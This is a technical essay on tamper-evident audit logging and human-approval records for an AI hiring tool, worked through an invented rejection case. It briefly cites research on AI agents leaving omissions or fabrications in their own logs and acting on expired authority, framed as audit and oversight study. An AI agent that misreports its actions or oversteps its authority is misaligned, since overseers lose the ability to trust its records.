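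Trees also make lawful deletion easier. The company can erase an entry and keep its hash, and the proofs for all other entries will still work. A data protection authority might, however, regard the hash as personal data. Crosby and Wallach also store in each branch a summary of the entries below it, such as the highest value of some field. If that field held the date until which the company must keep an entry, an auditor could confirm that every deleted branch contained only expired entries.

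### Signed summaries and witnesses

Without a signature, the company could accuse the auditor of inventing the root. To prevent this, the company signs the root, the number of entries and the time with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes a signed root as a commitment that makes misbehaviour undeniable. If the company signs two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that it kept two histories. But signing does not stop the company from rewriting its log, because it holds the key and can sign the new version.

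The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites in order to expose any issued to the wrong people. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), an experimental internet specification, defines the tree and both kinds of proof. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who holds the receipt can later request an inclusion proof, and a log that cannot supply one has not operated correctly. *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a 2026 draft by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, would build the logging into the certificate itself.

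Under Certificate Transparency, browsers can refuse any certificate that comes without a receipt, so website owners have a strong reason to make sure theirs are logged. A recruitment log lacks this incentive because a rejection letter is just as effective if nobody logged the decision behind it.

The 2021 specification also acknowledges that a dishonest log operator can show different trees to different readers, and each tree will pass every check. The logistics company could give the market surveillance authority a tree containing 10:04:07 and the auditor one containing 10:14:07. Neither would notice unless they compared roots. The specification leaves this problem to other mechanisms and says readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

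Witnesses are one such mechanism. Under *tlog witness*, an open specification, the log's operator sends each new signed summary and a consistency proof to several outside witnesses. Each witness checks the new summary against the last one it saw and adds its own timestamped signature. It needs to store only the latest summary and never sees R-2208 or any other entry. A reader accepts a summary only if enough witnesses have signed it. A companion document, *tlog cosignature*, describes this as a way to prevent split views.

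How many witnesses and signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are three witnesses and readers require two signatures, any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member. The company could then show different readers conflicting histories only if a shared witness signed both, so one dishonest witness can defeat the scheme. With five witnesses and four required signatures, any two groups of four share at least three members, so the scheme can survive two dishonest witnesses. In general, two groups of k witnesses out of n share at least 2k − n members. A new witness's first signature means little, because the witness has no earlier summary to compare with the current one.

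A company could publish its roots on a public blockchain instead. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares five ways of anchoring a log and finds that only a blockchain works without the parties agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. That matters less for a European employer, because a qualified timestamp service under eIDAS can already serve as the neutral party. The paper also acknowledges that publishing a root does not make the records behind it available, so if the company loses R-2208, it cannot recover the record from the root.

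### What an intact log leaves open

Suppose the log passes all these checks, and the company claims that a recruiter confirmed every rejection it sent in March. The log contains 190 rejections, each with a confirmation. It would contain the same entries if the company had also sent a 191st rejection that no recruiter had confirmed, without logging it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that records alone cannot settle a claim if the same records could exist whether the claim is true or false. A checker who sees only those records must reach the same verdict in both cases, so a checker who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the root hashes don't change this, because they cover only the entries the company submitted, and those entries are the same in both cases.

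The remedy is a second record that the company's HR staff do not write. If the mail provider's log shows 191 rejection letters, one more than the HR log, somebody has to explain the difference. Zhao describes a constructed case in which an AI agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. The fourth email does not prove that the agent hid something, because a person may have sent it from the same account. Zhao's argument assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the audited party's control. In a small company, the same administrator may run both the mail server and the HR system, in which case the second log adds little evidence.

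A second record is often missing in practice. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and found that in all of them, only the software that runs the agent writes the record. When the study altered records and asked AI models to examine them, the best model noticed only half of the alterations. According to Zhao, a hash chain over that software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. A hash chain is designed to detect changes made after entries are written, and nobody had changed these entries.

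Gaps in the numbering reveal some omissions, but only on channels that pass through the recorder. If a recruiter sends a rejection from her own email account, for example, there is no gap in the R partition. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of AI agents do, numbers each communication channel separately and acknowledges this limit.

Entries can also disappear by accident. In one of Shaw's experiments, the database confirmed each entry as saved before writing it to disk. Shaw then crashed the database. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the system had already announced, and every chain still passed verification because it simply ended earlier.

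Shaw's main design avoids this by saving the entry before announcing the decision. The HR system could likewise wait to send the rejection letter until R-2208 was saved to disk. That would protect the company from crashes, but not from an employee who sends the letter by hand.

A dishonest administrator has a similar opportunity before each outside copy is made. In Shaw's system, several hundred of the newest entries could be waiting for a signed summary, and an administrator could delete them without breaking the remaining chain. If the logistics company sends out a root only at midnight, its staff have almost fourteen hours to change R-2207. Sending roots more often shortens that period. Beshane's design also immediately returns a signed receipt for each decision, which the recipient can later use to demand the matching entry. The receipt gives little protection if the only person who holds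 it works for the company.

Rollback needs no forgery. The company could restore its backup from 19 March, removing all the entries from 20 March, and the older copy would pass every check because it was once the real log. Beshane explicitly leaves this attack out of scope. An outside copy of a later root exposes it, as does a witness that has a record of a larger log. Readers should therefore require a witness signature that is recent as well as valid. A reader who ignores the witnesses can still accept an old copy, or a different history from the one the company showed somebody else.

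Cryptography helps least with entries that were false when they were recorded. Beshane's system does not verify the user names and times it receives. Giving each recruiter a personal security key would make it harder for a colleague to confirm a rejection under the recruiter's name. Frequently sending the log's root outside the company would limit backdating, because an entry timestamped 10:14 should be included under the root sent at 11:00.

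### Are access controls and backups enough?

The company already restricts access to its database and backs it up every night, and nobody has accused an administrator of rewriting anything, so its IT manager might reasonably ask whether these cryptographic measures are worth the trouble. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A backup can also replace an outside hash if a separate firm holds it and the company cannot overwrite it, but the checker would then have to compare whole copies of the log instead of 64 characters.

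This is a good answer for the company's own management, who can find out who had administrator rights in March and question them, but the applicant can do neither. If the live log and the company's backup disagree, the applicant has to rely on the company to say which is wrong. If they agree, the same person may have changed both. Without evidence held outside the company, the applicant has to take the company's word on the point in dispute.

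The checking software matters for the same reason. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that if only the program that made a record can verify it, the reader still has to trust whoever made the program. Its author promotes his own tool, but the argument is sound. Published formats such as the Certificate Transparency tree avoid this problem by letting the applicant's expert write a separate checker.

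An employer with one ranking tool could email the day's root every evening to someone with no reason to protect the employer, such as the works council, which represents employees in many European companies. It probably does not need five witnesses or a blockchain. In October 2028 the works council could look up the root for 20 March, and the employer could not make a display time of 10:04:07 match it unless someone had changed the entry before the email was sent.

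## How one case is rebuilt from partitioned logs

The applicant's lawyer can now tell whether anybody edited R-2207. But her client's complaint involves six entries in three partitions. A sound hash chain in R does not show whether the recruiter confirmed the rejection before or after the tool returned its score in M, or whether the two entries concern the same application. To rebuild the case, somebody has to put entries from different partitions in order, make sure none are missing, and tie them to APP-7315.

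### Why logs are split

A company filling one vacancy could log everything in a single sequence. The vendor may be scoring applications for hundreds of employers at once, and those events are harder to fit into one sequence. Apache Kafka, open-source software widely used to store and pass on streams of events, sorts events into topics and splits each topic into partitions. Kafka's *Introduction*, from an older version of the manual, explains that splitting a log lets it outgrow a single server and lets several programs read it in parallel.

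Splitting the log also helps keep customers' data separate. If each employer has its own partition, the vendor can give one employer's log to an authority without exposing other employers' applicants. A company may also split a log to keep some records longer than others. According to Apache Kafka's *Getting Started*, in the current manual, engineers set the retention period for a whole topic, after which Kafka discards old events. If the company wanted to keep letters longer than scores, partitions A, M and R would therefore have to be separate Kafka topics.

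Kafka gives each entry in a partition a number, called an offset, and every reader receives that partition's entries in the order Kafka stored them. Splitting a log into several partitions loses the order between entries in different partitions, as the older manual and Cloudera's *Record order and assignment*, the documentation of a company that sells Kafka-based software, both state explicitly. A topic with only one partition has a complete order, but only one program in each group of readers can work through it, which limits speed.

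### Choosing the partition key

When an event has a key, Kafka hashes the key, divides the hash by the number of partitions and uses the remainder to pick a partition, as the programming site Baeldung explains. Events with the same key therefore go to the same partition, but only while the number of partitions stays the same. With 12 partitions, a key whose hash is 110 goes to partition 2. If engineers add four partitions, the same key goes to partition 14. A hiring case can stay open for weeks, so if partitions are added during that time, A-5520 could easily land in one partition on 14 March and the other five entries in another on 20 March.

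The choice of key decides how much of a case a reader can put in order without relying on clocks:

| Partition key | Entries of APP-7315 in one sequence | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | All six | Each case has its own order | Old cases and new ones share partitions, so deletion by date is harder |
| Service | Only those from the same program | Each team or company controls its own log | The step from score to review crosses partitions |
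| Day | The five from 20 March | Old days are easy to delete | One partition takes the whole day's traffic |
| Customer | All six | Employers' data stay apart | One large employer can overload its partition |

The invented log is keyed by event type, which has much the same drawback as keying by service. Taghdisi, whose personal site covers software design, argues that keying by event type preserves no useful sequence. In Taghdisi's example, a shop puts order creations and cancellations in different partitions. Two programs then process them in parallel, and one may handle a cancellation before the order exists. Taghdisi concludes that if one event must precede another for the same order or customer, the key has to be that order's or customer's identifier.

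That is good advice for programs that act on events as they arrive. Someone reading the log seven months later can manage with a less suitable key if the entries refer to each other. For a hosted recruitment tool, a sensible compromise might be a separate topic for each employer and month, with the case number as the key. A case that runs from March into April would then be split across two topics, but the reader would know which came first.

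### An approval that seems to come before the score

In the original case, eight hours separate the score from the review. Suppose instead that the tool scores each application when the recruiter opens it, and that the vendor's server, which writes both M entries, has a clock that runs 20 seconds fast:

| Event | Entry | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application received | A-5520 | 14 March, 16:40:22 | 14 March, 16:40:22 |
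| Model called | M-90311 | 20 March, 10:14:03 | 20 March, 10:14:23 |
| Score returned | M-90312 | 20 March, 10:14:05 | 20 March, 10:14:25 |
| Case shown to recruiter | R-2207 | 20 March, 10:14:07 | 20 March, 10:14:07 |
| Recruiter confirms | R-2208 | 20 March, 10:14:19 | 20 March, 10:14:19 |
| Letter sent | A-6004 | 20 March, 18:00:00 | 20 March, 18:00:00 |

A reader who merges the partitions by timestamp will put R-2208 ahead of both M entries. The recruiter then appears to have confirmed the recommendation six seconds before the tool made it, and a lawyer might well conclude that somebody invented the approval. The entries within each partition are still in the right order, so the error is only in the merged version.

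Even an eight-hour gap is not completely safe. If the company is in Germany and the vendor's server is in Sydney, a program that writes local time without a time zone would log the original score at 12:00:05 instead of 02:00:05, nearly two hours after the recruiter confirmed it.

With the case number as the key, all six entries go to one partition, so the reader can sort them by offset and ignore the clocks. This works only if the entries reach the log in the right order. Aiven, which hosts Kafka, points out in *Does Apache Kafka® really preserve message ordering?* that network delays can change the order when several programs write to the log. So can batching, where a program saves up entries and sends them together. If the vendor's server sends its entries once a minute, the score could still arrive after the confirmation.

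The tool can prevent this by returning the score only after the log has acknowledged M-90312, so the recruiter cannot see an unlogged score. Shaw's rule of saving a decision before announcing it works the same way.

### Missing entries and missing partitions

A gap in Kafka's offsets can point to a deleted entry, but it doesn't prove tampering, because normal operation also leaves gaps. Andrew, answering a question on a Kafka mailing list in June 2023, explained that a cancelled transaction leaves a gap for readers who see only completed transactions. Compaction, which saves space by removing older entries that share a key with a newer one, also leaves gaps.

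Compaction can delete evidence if the case number is the key. Of the six entries with the key APP-7315, Kafka might keep only the latest, the rejection letter, and delete the approval. Engineers should therefore turn compaction off for an audit log.

A more reliable method is for the writing program to number each entry before sending it, as the HR system does with R-2207 and R-2208. Kafka has a similar optional feature. According to DZone's *Is Apache Kafka Providing Real Message Ordering*, the server accepts an entry only if its number is one higher than the last one from the same program in that partition. This catches losses and duplicates on the way to the log, but the numbering can start again when the program restarts, so it cannot replace permanent numbers in the entries. Adding permanent numbers takes extra work, because even a simple rule-based system does not produce sequence numbers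 or hash chains by itself (Solozobov, 2026, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*).

Permanent numbers reveal entries missing from the middle of a partition, but not from its end. If somebody deletes everything after R-2570, the remaining numbers still run without a break. And if the company hands over only partitions A and M and claims that it never logged reviews, there is no R partition to check for gaps.

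A periodic seal covers both situations. Every hour, a program writes down the latest entry of every partition and the hash that commits to everything up to that entry, and sends the list to someone whom management does not control, such as the works council. If the vendor keeps the M partition, it has to supply M's latest number and hash. The seal for 19:00 on 20 March might look like this, with invented hashes again:

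| Partition | Latest entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| A | A-6190 | 4be2 |
| M | M-90788 | 0d57 |
| R | R-2580 | a6f3 |

In October, an auditor takes this seal and asks the company for all three partitions. If R-2208 is missing, the numbering jumps from R-2207 to R-2209. If the company has renumbered the entries to close the gap, the hash no longer matches. If it has cut off the last ten entries, the file stops at R-2570 instead of R-2580. If the company claims that R never existed, the seal shows that it did. Each seal should also have its own number and contain the hash of the previous one, so the auditor can tell if a seal is missing.

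Every seal has to include idle partitions with their old numbers, because otherwise the auditor could not tell a partition in which nothing happened from one that somebody removed. The auditor still cannot use the seals to find a partition that never appeared in any of them. For example, the company might review applications for senior posts on a separate screen and never seal that screen's log. To find that log, the auditor would need a list of partitions from another source, such as the software's configuration.

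An entry that seems to be missing may be in the wrong place. According to the release notes for Kafka 4.1.2, that version fixed a rare bug that could send an event to the wrong topic. It is therefore worth searching every partition for APP-7315 before declaring an entry missing.

Seals can also settle the order of entries in different partitions. Suppose the 10:00 seal lists M-90788 and R-2200 as the last entries in their partitions. M-90312 was already in the log and R-2208 was not, so the score came first, whatever their timestamps. This does not help in the version with the fast clock, because both entries first appear in the 11:00 seal. The sealing program reads M before R, so a seal can include an approval but miss its score if both were written after the program finished reading M. The auditor should check the next seal before concluding that the score is missing.

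### Erasing data from an append-only log

The GDPR limits how long companies may keep personal data and gives people a right to have it erased. Exceptions to that right include data that the law requires a company to keep and data needed for legal claims. If the applicant asks for erasure in May 2028, the company can refuse to erase any logs that the AI Act requires it to keep until September.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has addressed the conflict between erasure and append-only records in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines were drafted in April 2025 and finalised in July 2026 with very few changes, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. They mainly address shared databases rather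 than a company's own audit log, and parts of them exclude blockchains that one organisation runs for itself. But the EDPB adds that its protective measures may be useful for any blockchain, and an hourly seal raises a similar problem because management cannot take it back from the works council.

The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, so an employer cannot refuse an erasure request simply because its log is append-only. The employer can prepare for such a request in three main ways.

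The simplest method is to delete a whole partition once everything in it has expired. Suppose the company starts a new R partition every month. In October it deletes the one for March, keeps the seals, and logs who deleted the partition and under which rule. An auditor can still see how many entries the partition contained and why it was deleted, but nobody can check the contents any more. If an applicant complains before the deletion date, the company can copy out that applicant's entries, along with the inclusion proofs that link them to the sealed hash, and delete the rest.

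A company that has to erase one person's data sooner can encrypt the entries for each application with a separate key and destroy that key. The encrypted text stays in place, so the hashes and numbers still match. The EDPB warns that encrypted data are still personal data, and that destroying the key protects people only until somebody breaks the encryption. It does not protect them if a copy of the key has leaked, and a nightly backup that includes the keys would leave a copy behind. If the case number, APP-7315, remains readable in the log and the careers site still links it to a name, anyone with access to both can still see when a recruiter dealt with that person's application.

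The EDPB prefers to keep personal data out of the log. The log then contains only proof that a record existed, such as a keyed hash, while an ordinary database holds the application, the score and the decision. The database records are easy to erase, but the remaining log entry is worth very little as evidence. The EDPB describes such an entry as having lost its meaning, apart from helping others to verify the rest of the chain. After erasure, the company could prove that R-2208 existed on 20 March but not that it was a confirmation. So whichever method it uses, the employer needs to work out how long applicants can bring claims before it decides when to erase.

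A leftover hash may still be personal data, depending largely on what else survives. The EDPB treats the hash of somebody's data as personal data even if the company added a secret key or a salt, the long random value that makes guessing impractical. Once the company has destroyed the key or salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided that the hash function is still secure and no copy of the key or salt leaked. A plain hash of R-2208 lacks this protection. The hash in a seal covers thousands of entries. After the company has deleted them all, a person would have to guess every one correctly to learn anything about APP-7315, so that hash is very unlikely to identify anyone.

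Whether a hash is personal data can also depend on who holds it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follow the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The hash of R-2208 is personal data for the company as long as the company has the entry. An outside auditor who holds only the hash might be unable to identify anyone. But the draft also counts identification with other people's help if that help is reasonably likely, and an auditor can ask the HR department. A company would be unwise to assume that every hash it sends out is anonymous.

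The R partition also contains data about the recruiter. The draft gives the example of taxi location data, which a firm collects to plan routes but which also show when drivers take breaks. Review times show at least as much about recruiter 07, even without her name. Destroying the applicants' keys will not make it lawful for her manager to keep years of figures on how fast she works.

Correcting an entry in an append-only log is easier than erasing it. The EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling an earlier one can sometimes satisfy the right to rectification. If the HR system logged the wrong time in R-2207, the company could add a correction and leave the original visible.

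### Identifiers that tie entries to a case

The correlation identifier comes from software in which programs send each other messages. Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Correlation Identifier*, part of a catalogue of designs for connecting business software, puts a request's identifier in the reply so that the program receiving the reply can tell which of its requests was answered. Apache Camel's *Correlation Identifier*, the documentation of a tool based on these designs, extends the idea to a whole conversation or business process. APP-7315 is an identifier of this wider kind.

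Many web services also produce a more technical identifier automatically. W3C's *Trace Context*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a header that programs attach to their requests. This is its sample:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

HexDocs' *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, which documents one implementation, gives the lengths of the header's four fields. The first field is the version, 00. The next 32 characters identify the trace and stay the same as the request passes from program to program. The 16 characters after that identify the operation that made the latest call, usually called the parent. In the last field, 01 means that the caller may have recorded the trace.

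Suppose the HR system calls the ranking tool, which then calls a language model on another server. Both calls carry the identifier beginning 0af7, but the ranking tool replaces b7ad6b7169203331 with an identifier for its own operation. An engineer can use the parent identifiers to work out which program called which.

According to the W3C's announcement of the standard, Trace Context identifies individual requests. APP-7315 involves at least five: submitting the application, scoring it overnight, opening the case, confirming the rejection and sending the letter. The scoring trace ended at about 02:00:05. When the recruiter opened the case eight hours later, her browser's request started a new, unconnected trace. The software therefore has to store the identifier APP-7315 with the case and write it into every log entry for that case.

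The case number groups the entries but does not show which one led to which. If the tool scores the application twice, both scores carry the number APP-7315, and a reader cannot tell which one the recruiter saw. A causation identifier fills this gap by recording the number of the entry that directly led to the current one. The causation identifier in R-2207 would be M-90312, and the one in R-2208 would be R-2207. This also solves the fast-clock problem without changing the partition key, because the HR system could not have referred to M-90312 before that entry had a number.

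Sometimes logging starts before the case number exists. Kainan and Hershman describe this problem for AI agents that write software, where the finished change gets its identifier only after the work is done. In recruitment, the careers site might analyse a CV as soon as the applicant uploads it, before the applicant submits the form and gets a case number. The log then needs an entry that links the upload's temporary identifier to the case number, APP-7315.

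The vendor and the company also have to agree on identifiers. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that, in systems built on these models, the records of a single incident are often spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. They propose shared identifiers and event formats so that an investigator can combine records from several organisations.

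Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, would reduce the need for such joins by putting everything about a decision into one record, including the model's output and any human override. None of the more than 25 existing formats Solozobov surveyed covered all of this. A single record would be easier to read, but in an append-only log the software cannot go back at 10:14 and add the recruiter's decision to a record it wrote at 02:00. If it waits for the decision before writing, a case that nobody reviews leaves no record at all. Separate entries seem safer, and the software could still add a combined record at the end.

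### How joins fail

Even with good identifiers, a search for APP-7315 can miss entries or return misleading ones:

| Failure | What the reader finds | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A queue or the vendor's system drops the identifier | A score with no link to a case | List entries without a case number, and compare the number of scores with the number of applications |
| A retry reuses the identifier of the first call | Two scores for what looks like one call | Search for call identifiers with more than one result |
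| Sampling discards traces | Steps with no technical record | Compare the number of traces with the number of decisions |
| One approval covers many cases | A rejection letter with no approval of its own | Count the cases under each approval, and search for letters without one |

A lost trace identifier usually causes no error message. Dapr, a tool that connects services, creates a new identifier whenever a request arrives without one, according to its *W3C trace context overview*. The rest of the process then looks like a separate, complete trace. An engineer can find such cases by searching for traces that begin in a program that should never come first, such as the ranking tool.

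A queue can also cause an entry to be lost. Jepsen's *Bufstream 0.1.0*, a test report on a Kafka-compatible system, notes that by default, a program reading from Kafka may mark events as done before it has processed them. If the program then crashes, it skips those events when it restarts. If it was copying approvals into the audit log, the skipped approvals would be missing from the log but would remain in Kafka until they expired. The company could recover them if it compared the counts in Kafka and the audit log before then.

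Retries commonly cause duplicate scores. The HR system calls the tool, gets no answer within 30 seconds and calls again, but the first call was only slow. If the tool returns 63 the first time and 41 the second, the log needs to number each attempt separately and include a causation identifier that shows which score appeared on the screen.

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. If the tracing software keeps one in 100, selecting each trace independently, the chance that it keeps all five traces for APP-7315 is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. Solozobov suggests matching the amount of evidence to the risk, with complete records for high-stakes decisions. Rejecting a job application seems to be a high-stakes decision, so its audit entries should bypass sampling.

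Approvals that cover many cases are harder to interpret. A recruiter might approve 190 recommended rejections with one click. If the software logs this under a batch number, a search for APP-7315 finds no approval. If it writes 190 separate entries, the search finds one that looks like an individual review. Counting the recruiter's approvals in that same second would reveal the single click.

### Rebuilding APP-7315

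Suppose the company sealed its log every hour, the HR system and the ranking tool wrote causation identifiers, and nobody has deleted anything. In October 2028 the applicant's lawyer hires an expert to rebuild the original case, in which the tool scored the application overnight. The expert proceeds as follows:

1. He takes the case number from the rejection letter and searches every partition for it, including the one that the vendor keeps. He finds six entries.
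2. He starts with the entry for the letter and follows the causation identifiers back to the application.
3. He checks each partition's numbering and hashes against the seals that the works council received.
4. He uses the seals to put the partitions in order.
5. He searches for a second score, for other approvals by recruiter 07 in the same second, and for an approval that covers more than one case. He finds none.

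The result is a single chain. The trace column shows the first four characters of each invented trace identifier:

| Entry | Event | Caused by | Trace | First seal that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-5520 | Application received | None | a91c | 14 March, 17:00 |
| M-90311 | Model called | A-5520 | 0af7 | 20 March, 03:00 |
| M-90312 | Score of 41, reject | M-90311 | 0af7 | 20 March, 03:00 |
| R-2207 | Case shown to recruiter | M-90312 | 5e20 | 20 March, 11:00 |
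| R-2208 | Recruiter confirms | R-2207 | c3d8 | 20 March, 11:00 |
| A-6004 | Letter sent | R-2208 | 77b1 | 20 March, 19:00 |

The score was in the log by 03:00 and the recruiter's entries were not there at 10:00, so at least seven hours passed between them even if one of the clocks was wrong. The seals are too far apart to confirm the 12 seconds between R-2207 and R-2208, but both times come from the HR system's clock, so a constant error in that clock would not change the interval. The expert can report that someone using recruiter 07's account confirmed the tool's recommendation 12 seconds after the HR system logged the case as shown, and that the company sent the letter afterwards.

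The expert could establish less if the vendor had deleted its March entries in September. Solozobov says gaps in evidence can arise where separate systems keep their logs in different formats and for different periods. R-2207 would still refer to M-90312, and the 03:00 seal would show that M had passed that number. The expert could establish that the tool had written an entry before the recruiter saw the case, but not that the score was 41 or that the tool had recommended rejection. To avoid this, the company could copy the score and recommendation into R-2207, or require the vendor to keep its entries for as long as the company keeps its own.

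## What an approval record must contain

The expert's finding about recruiter 07 rests largely on R-2208, which consists of an account number, a case number, a time, a causation identifier and the word "confirmed". These fields don't show whether the recruiter had the power to disagree with the tool, or what was on her screen when she agreed with it.

The AI Act does not specify what an approval record for a recruitment tool must contain, so an employer has to derive the fields from the questions an authority or court is likely to ask.

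### When a record can answer a legal question

Jeroen Janssen proposes a test for such records in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report from July 2026. The test applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. It does not cover fairness or robustness because they concern a system's behaviour over many cases. Janssen counts a record as answering a question if some procedure could reliably determine the correct answer from it.

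Janssen argues that no such procedure can exist unless the record contains two things. The first is a type that places each event in the legal category the question is about. An event recorded as "decision by the person assigned to oversee the system" has such a type, unlike one recorded as "button 3 pressed". The second is the relation on which the answer depends, for instance that one event led to another, or that a permission was still valid when somebody used it. A log with types but no relations might show that an overseer made a decision and that a letter went out, but not whether the letter followed from the decision.

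One of Janssen's four worked examples is the question "was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether a person held the authority to intervene at the decision point and had a usable window of time to do it. Imagine two versions of the logistics company. In one, recruiter 07 can invite any applicant to an interview, whatever the score. In the other, the software greys out every button except "confirm" for applicants ranked below 150th. If she confirms the rejection in both, both companies log the same six entries, and no procedure that reads only those entries can tell the companies apart. (Zhao's proof about claims that records cannot settle rests on the same reasoning.)

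The log shows that the recruiter took 12 seconds, but not how much time she had. If the software would have confirmed the rejection automatically after 15 seconds, she had 15 seconds. If nothing would have happened until the letters went out at 18:00, she had almost eight hours, and perhaps a chance to change her mind after confirming. *ComplianceAtlas* reports a gap unless people can disregard, override and reverse an output, each within the operational response time. For APP-7315, the log would have to show that the recruiter could refuse the recommendation at 10:14 and, separately, that somebody could still withdraw a confirmed rejection before 18:00.

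Janssen presents the two features as necessary but not sufficient. An entry can have the right types and relations and still be incomplete or written in bad faith, and the overseer it describes may have been incompetent or acted too late. The claim also concerns only what the record can establish by itself. A court could still read the recruiter's job description, or question her, and conclude that she had the authority to disagree, but the company would then depend on her memory and on documents written for other purposes.

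Nobody had tested the criterion when Janssen published it. The planned experiment gives the same cases to three separate panels of practitioners from fields such as data protection and audit:

| Panel | Record it receives |
|---|---|
| A | Events, times and whether the system permitted each action |
| B | The same log plus a graph of how the events relate, without legal types |
| C | Relations and legal types |

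The panellists can answer yes, no or "cannot determine", and two coders independently establish the correct answers. As of July 2026, Janssen had not yet recruited anyone or reported any results.

A poor score for panel A would prove little, because its log leaves out the needed information by design. The comparison between panels B and C is more interesting, because data protection specialists might well supply the legal types themselves. They hardly need a label to recognise a medical certificate as health data. Janssen accepts that if panel B did as well as panel C on questions that depend on types, this would challenge the claim that a record needs both features.

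### What the proposed schemas record

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes logging six aspects of how people work with an AI system, namely transfers of authority, the system's declared role compared with its observed one, oversight checkpoints, repair episodes, grounding signals and ownership of the final decision. In the study of conversation, repair means correcting a misunderstanding, and grounding means establishing that both sides understand each other. Comparing the declared and observed roles would be useful in recruitment, where a vendor may declare its tool an aid to recruiters while a company rejects everyone the tool ranks low.

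The human override record in Solozobov's Decision Trace Schema is more detailed. It has fields for whether an override occurred, its type, the person's pseudonymous identifier, role and authorisation level, the system's and the person's outputs, the reason, the time, and how long the person took to override.

The schema requires the person's identity and reason only if somebody overrode the system or if the company classes the whole decision as a human one. If the company classes the rejection in APP-7315 as the model's output, the override record for recruiter 07's confirmation could consist of a single field, "override occurred: false". But the schema also lists "approval" as a type of override, so another company might log the same confirmation as an override, and the two companies' override rates would not be comparable. In that second case, the time to override would run from the system's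 output to the recruiter's click, which is 8 hours, 14 minutes and 14 seconds. A reader could easily mistake this for a long deliberation. The recruiter clicked 12 seconds after opening the case, but the override record would not show this because it has no field for when she opened it.

Ojewale and colleagues instead record approvals, risk waivers and attestations for models, datasets and deployments. Each entry names the decision's owner and gives the reason, the scope, any constraints and the supporting documents. At the logistics company, an approval would show who cleared version 3.2 of the ranking tool for use, and a waiver might allow its use until the end of April while a bias test was still running. R-2208 could usefully refer to such entries because they help to show whether the company should have been using the tool at all on 20 March, although they cannot show whether anybody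 read APP-7315.

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists only the reviewer's identity, reason and time as items to record for every oversight decision. In the comparison below, a dash means the proposal does not list the item separately.

| Item | *Interaction-Trace Gap* | Solozobov | Ojewale and colleagues | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
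| Person | Owner of the final decision | Pseudonymous identifier and role | Owner of the decision | Identity |
| Authority | Transfers of authority | Authorisation level | Scope and constraints of the approval | – |
| Material the person saw | – | The system's inputs, but not the screen | Supporting documents | – |
| Time | – | Time of override, and delay since the output | Time of the entry | Time |
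| Reason | – | For overrides and human decisions | Always | Always |
| Action that followed | – | Systems expected to use the decision (optional) | – | – |

None of the four firmly ties the approval to one action. Elastic, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, addresses this gap in its advice on approval gates. It recommends that each request name the exact action, target and parameters, and warns that approving a request without an explicit target can authorise far more than the reviewer intended. It also recommends that the reviewer see the evidence behind the proposal and decide before a deadline.

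### A fuller entry for APP-7315

The entry below shows what R-2208 might contain if the company had combined these ideas. Its values are invented, on the assumption that the recruiter rejected the applicant for lacking a required certificate.

| Field | Value | Record that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and role | Recruiter 07, assigned to oversee the ranking tool | Staff list and work schedule |
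| Kind of actor | Person, using a personal security key | Log of the sign-in service |
| Authority | Delegation D-31, version 2, valid throughout 2028: may reject or advance applicants for planning jobs | Register of delegations |
| Material displayed | Hash 9c41, covering the score, the explanation and the full application | Saved copy of the page |
| Model version and output | Version 3.2, entry M-90312 | Vendor's log |
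| Options offered | Confirm, invite to interview, refer to a colleague | Software settings on 20 March |
| Opened and decided | 10:14:07 and 10:14:19 | Web server's log |
| Reversible until | 18:00 | Schedule of the mail program |
| Decision | Reject, as recommended | Rejection letter |
| Reason | Required certificate missing, question 6 | The application |
| Action authorised | Letter job L-8830, letter hash e05b | Mail provider's log |

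With this entry, the company could answer Janssen's question about intervention. Recruiter 07 had a current delegation and two alternatives to confirming, and she or a colleague could reverse the decision until 18:00. The stated reason would also explain the 12 seconds.

The authority field refers to a specific version of a delegation because a job title such as "senior recruiter" would not show what she was authorised to do on that date. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) points out that an AI agent can choose the expected action while relying on a draft, an expired waiver or an exception meant for another field, and that ordinary measures of success would still count the result as correct. Similarly, if the recruiter's delegation had expired on 15 March, she would have had no authority to reject this applicant, even if that was the right decision.

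The paper's system, MATRIX, keeps versions of each authority and records which decisions depended on them, so that an organisation can find the affected work when an authority changes. Phi, the language model in the test, never proposed escalation, but a fixed rule forced it whenever a required kind of authority was missing. An HR system could use a similar rule to refuse a confirmation from any account without a current delegation.

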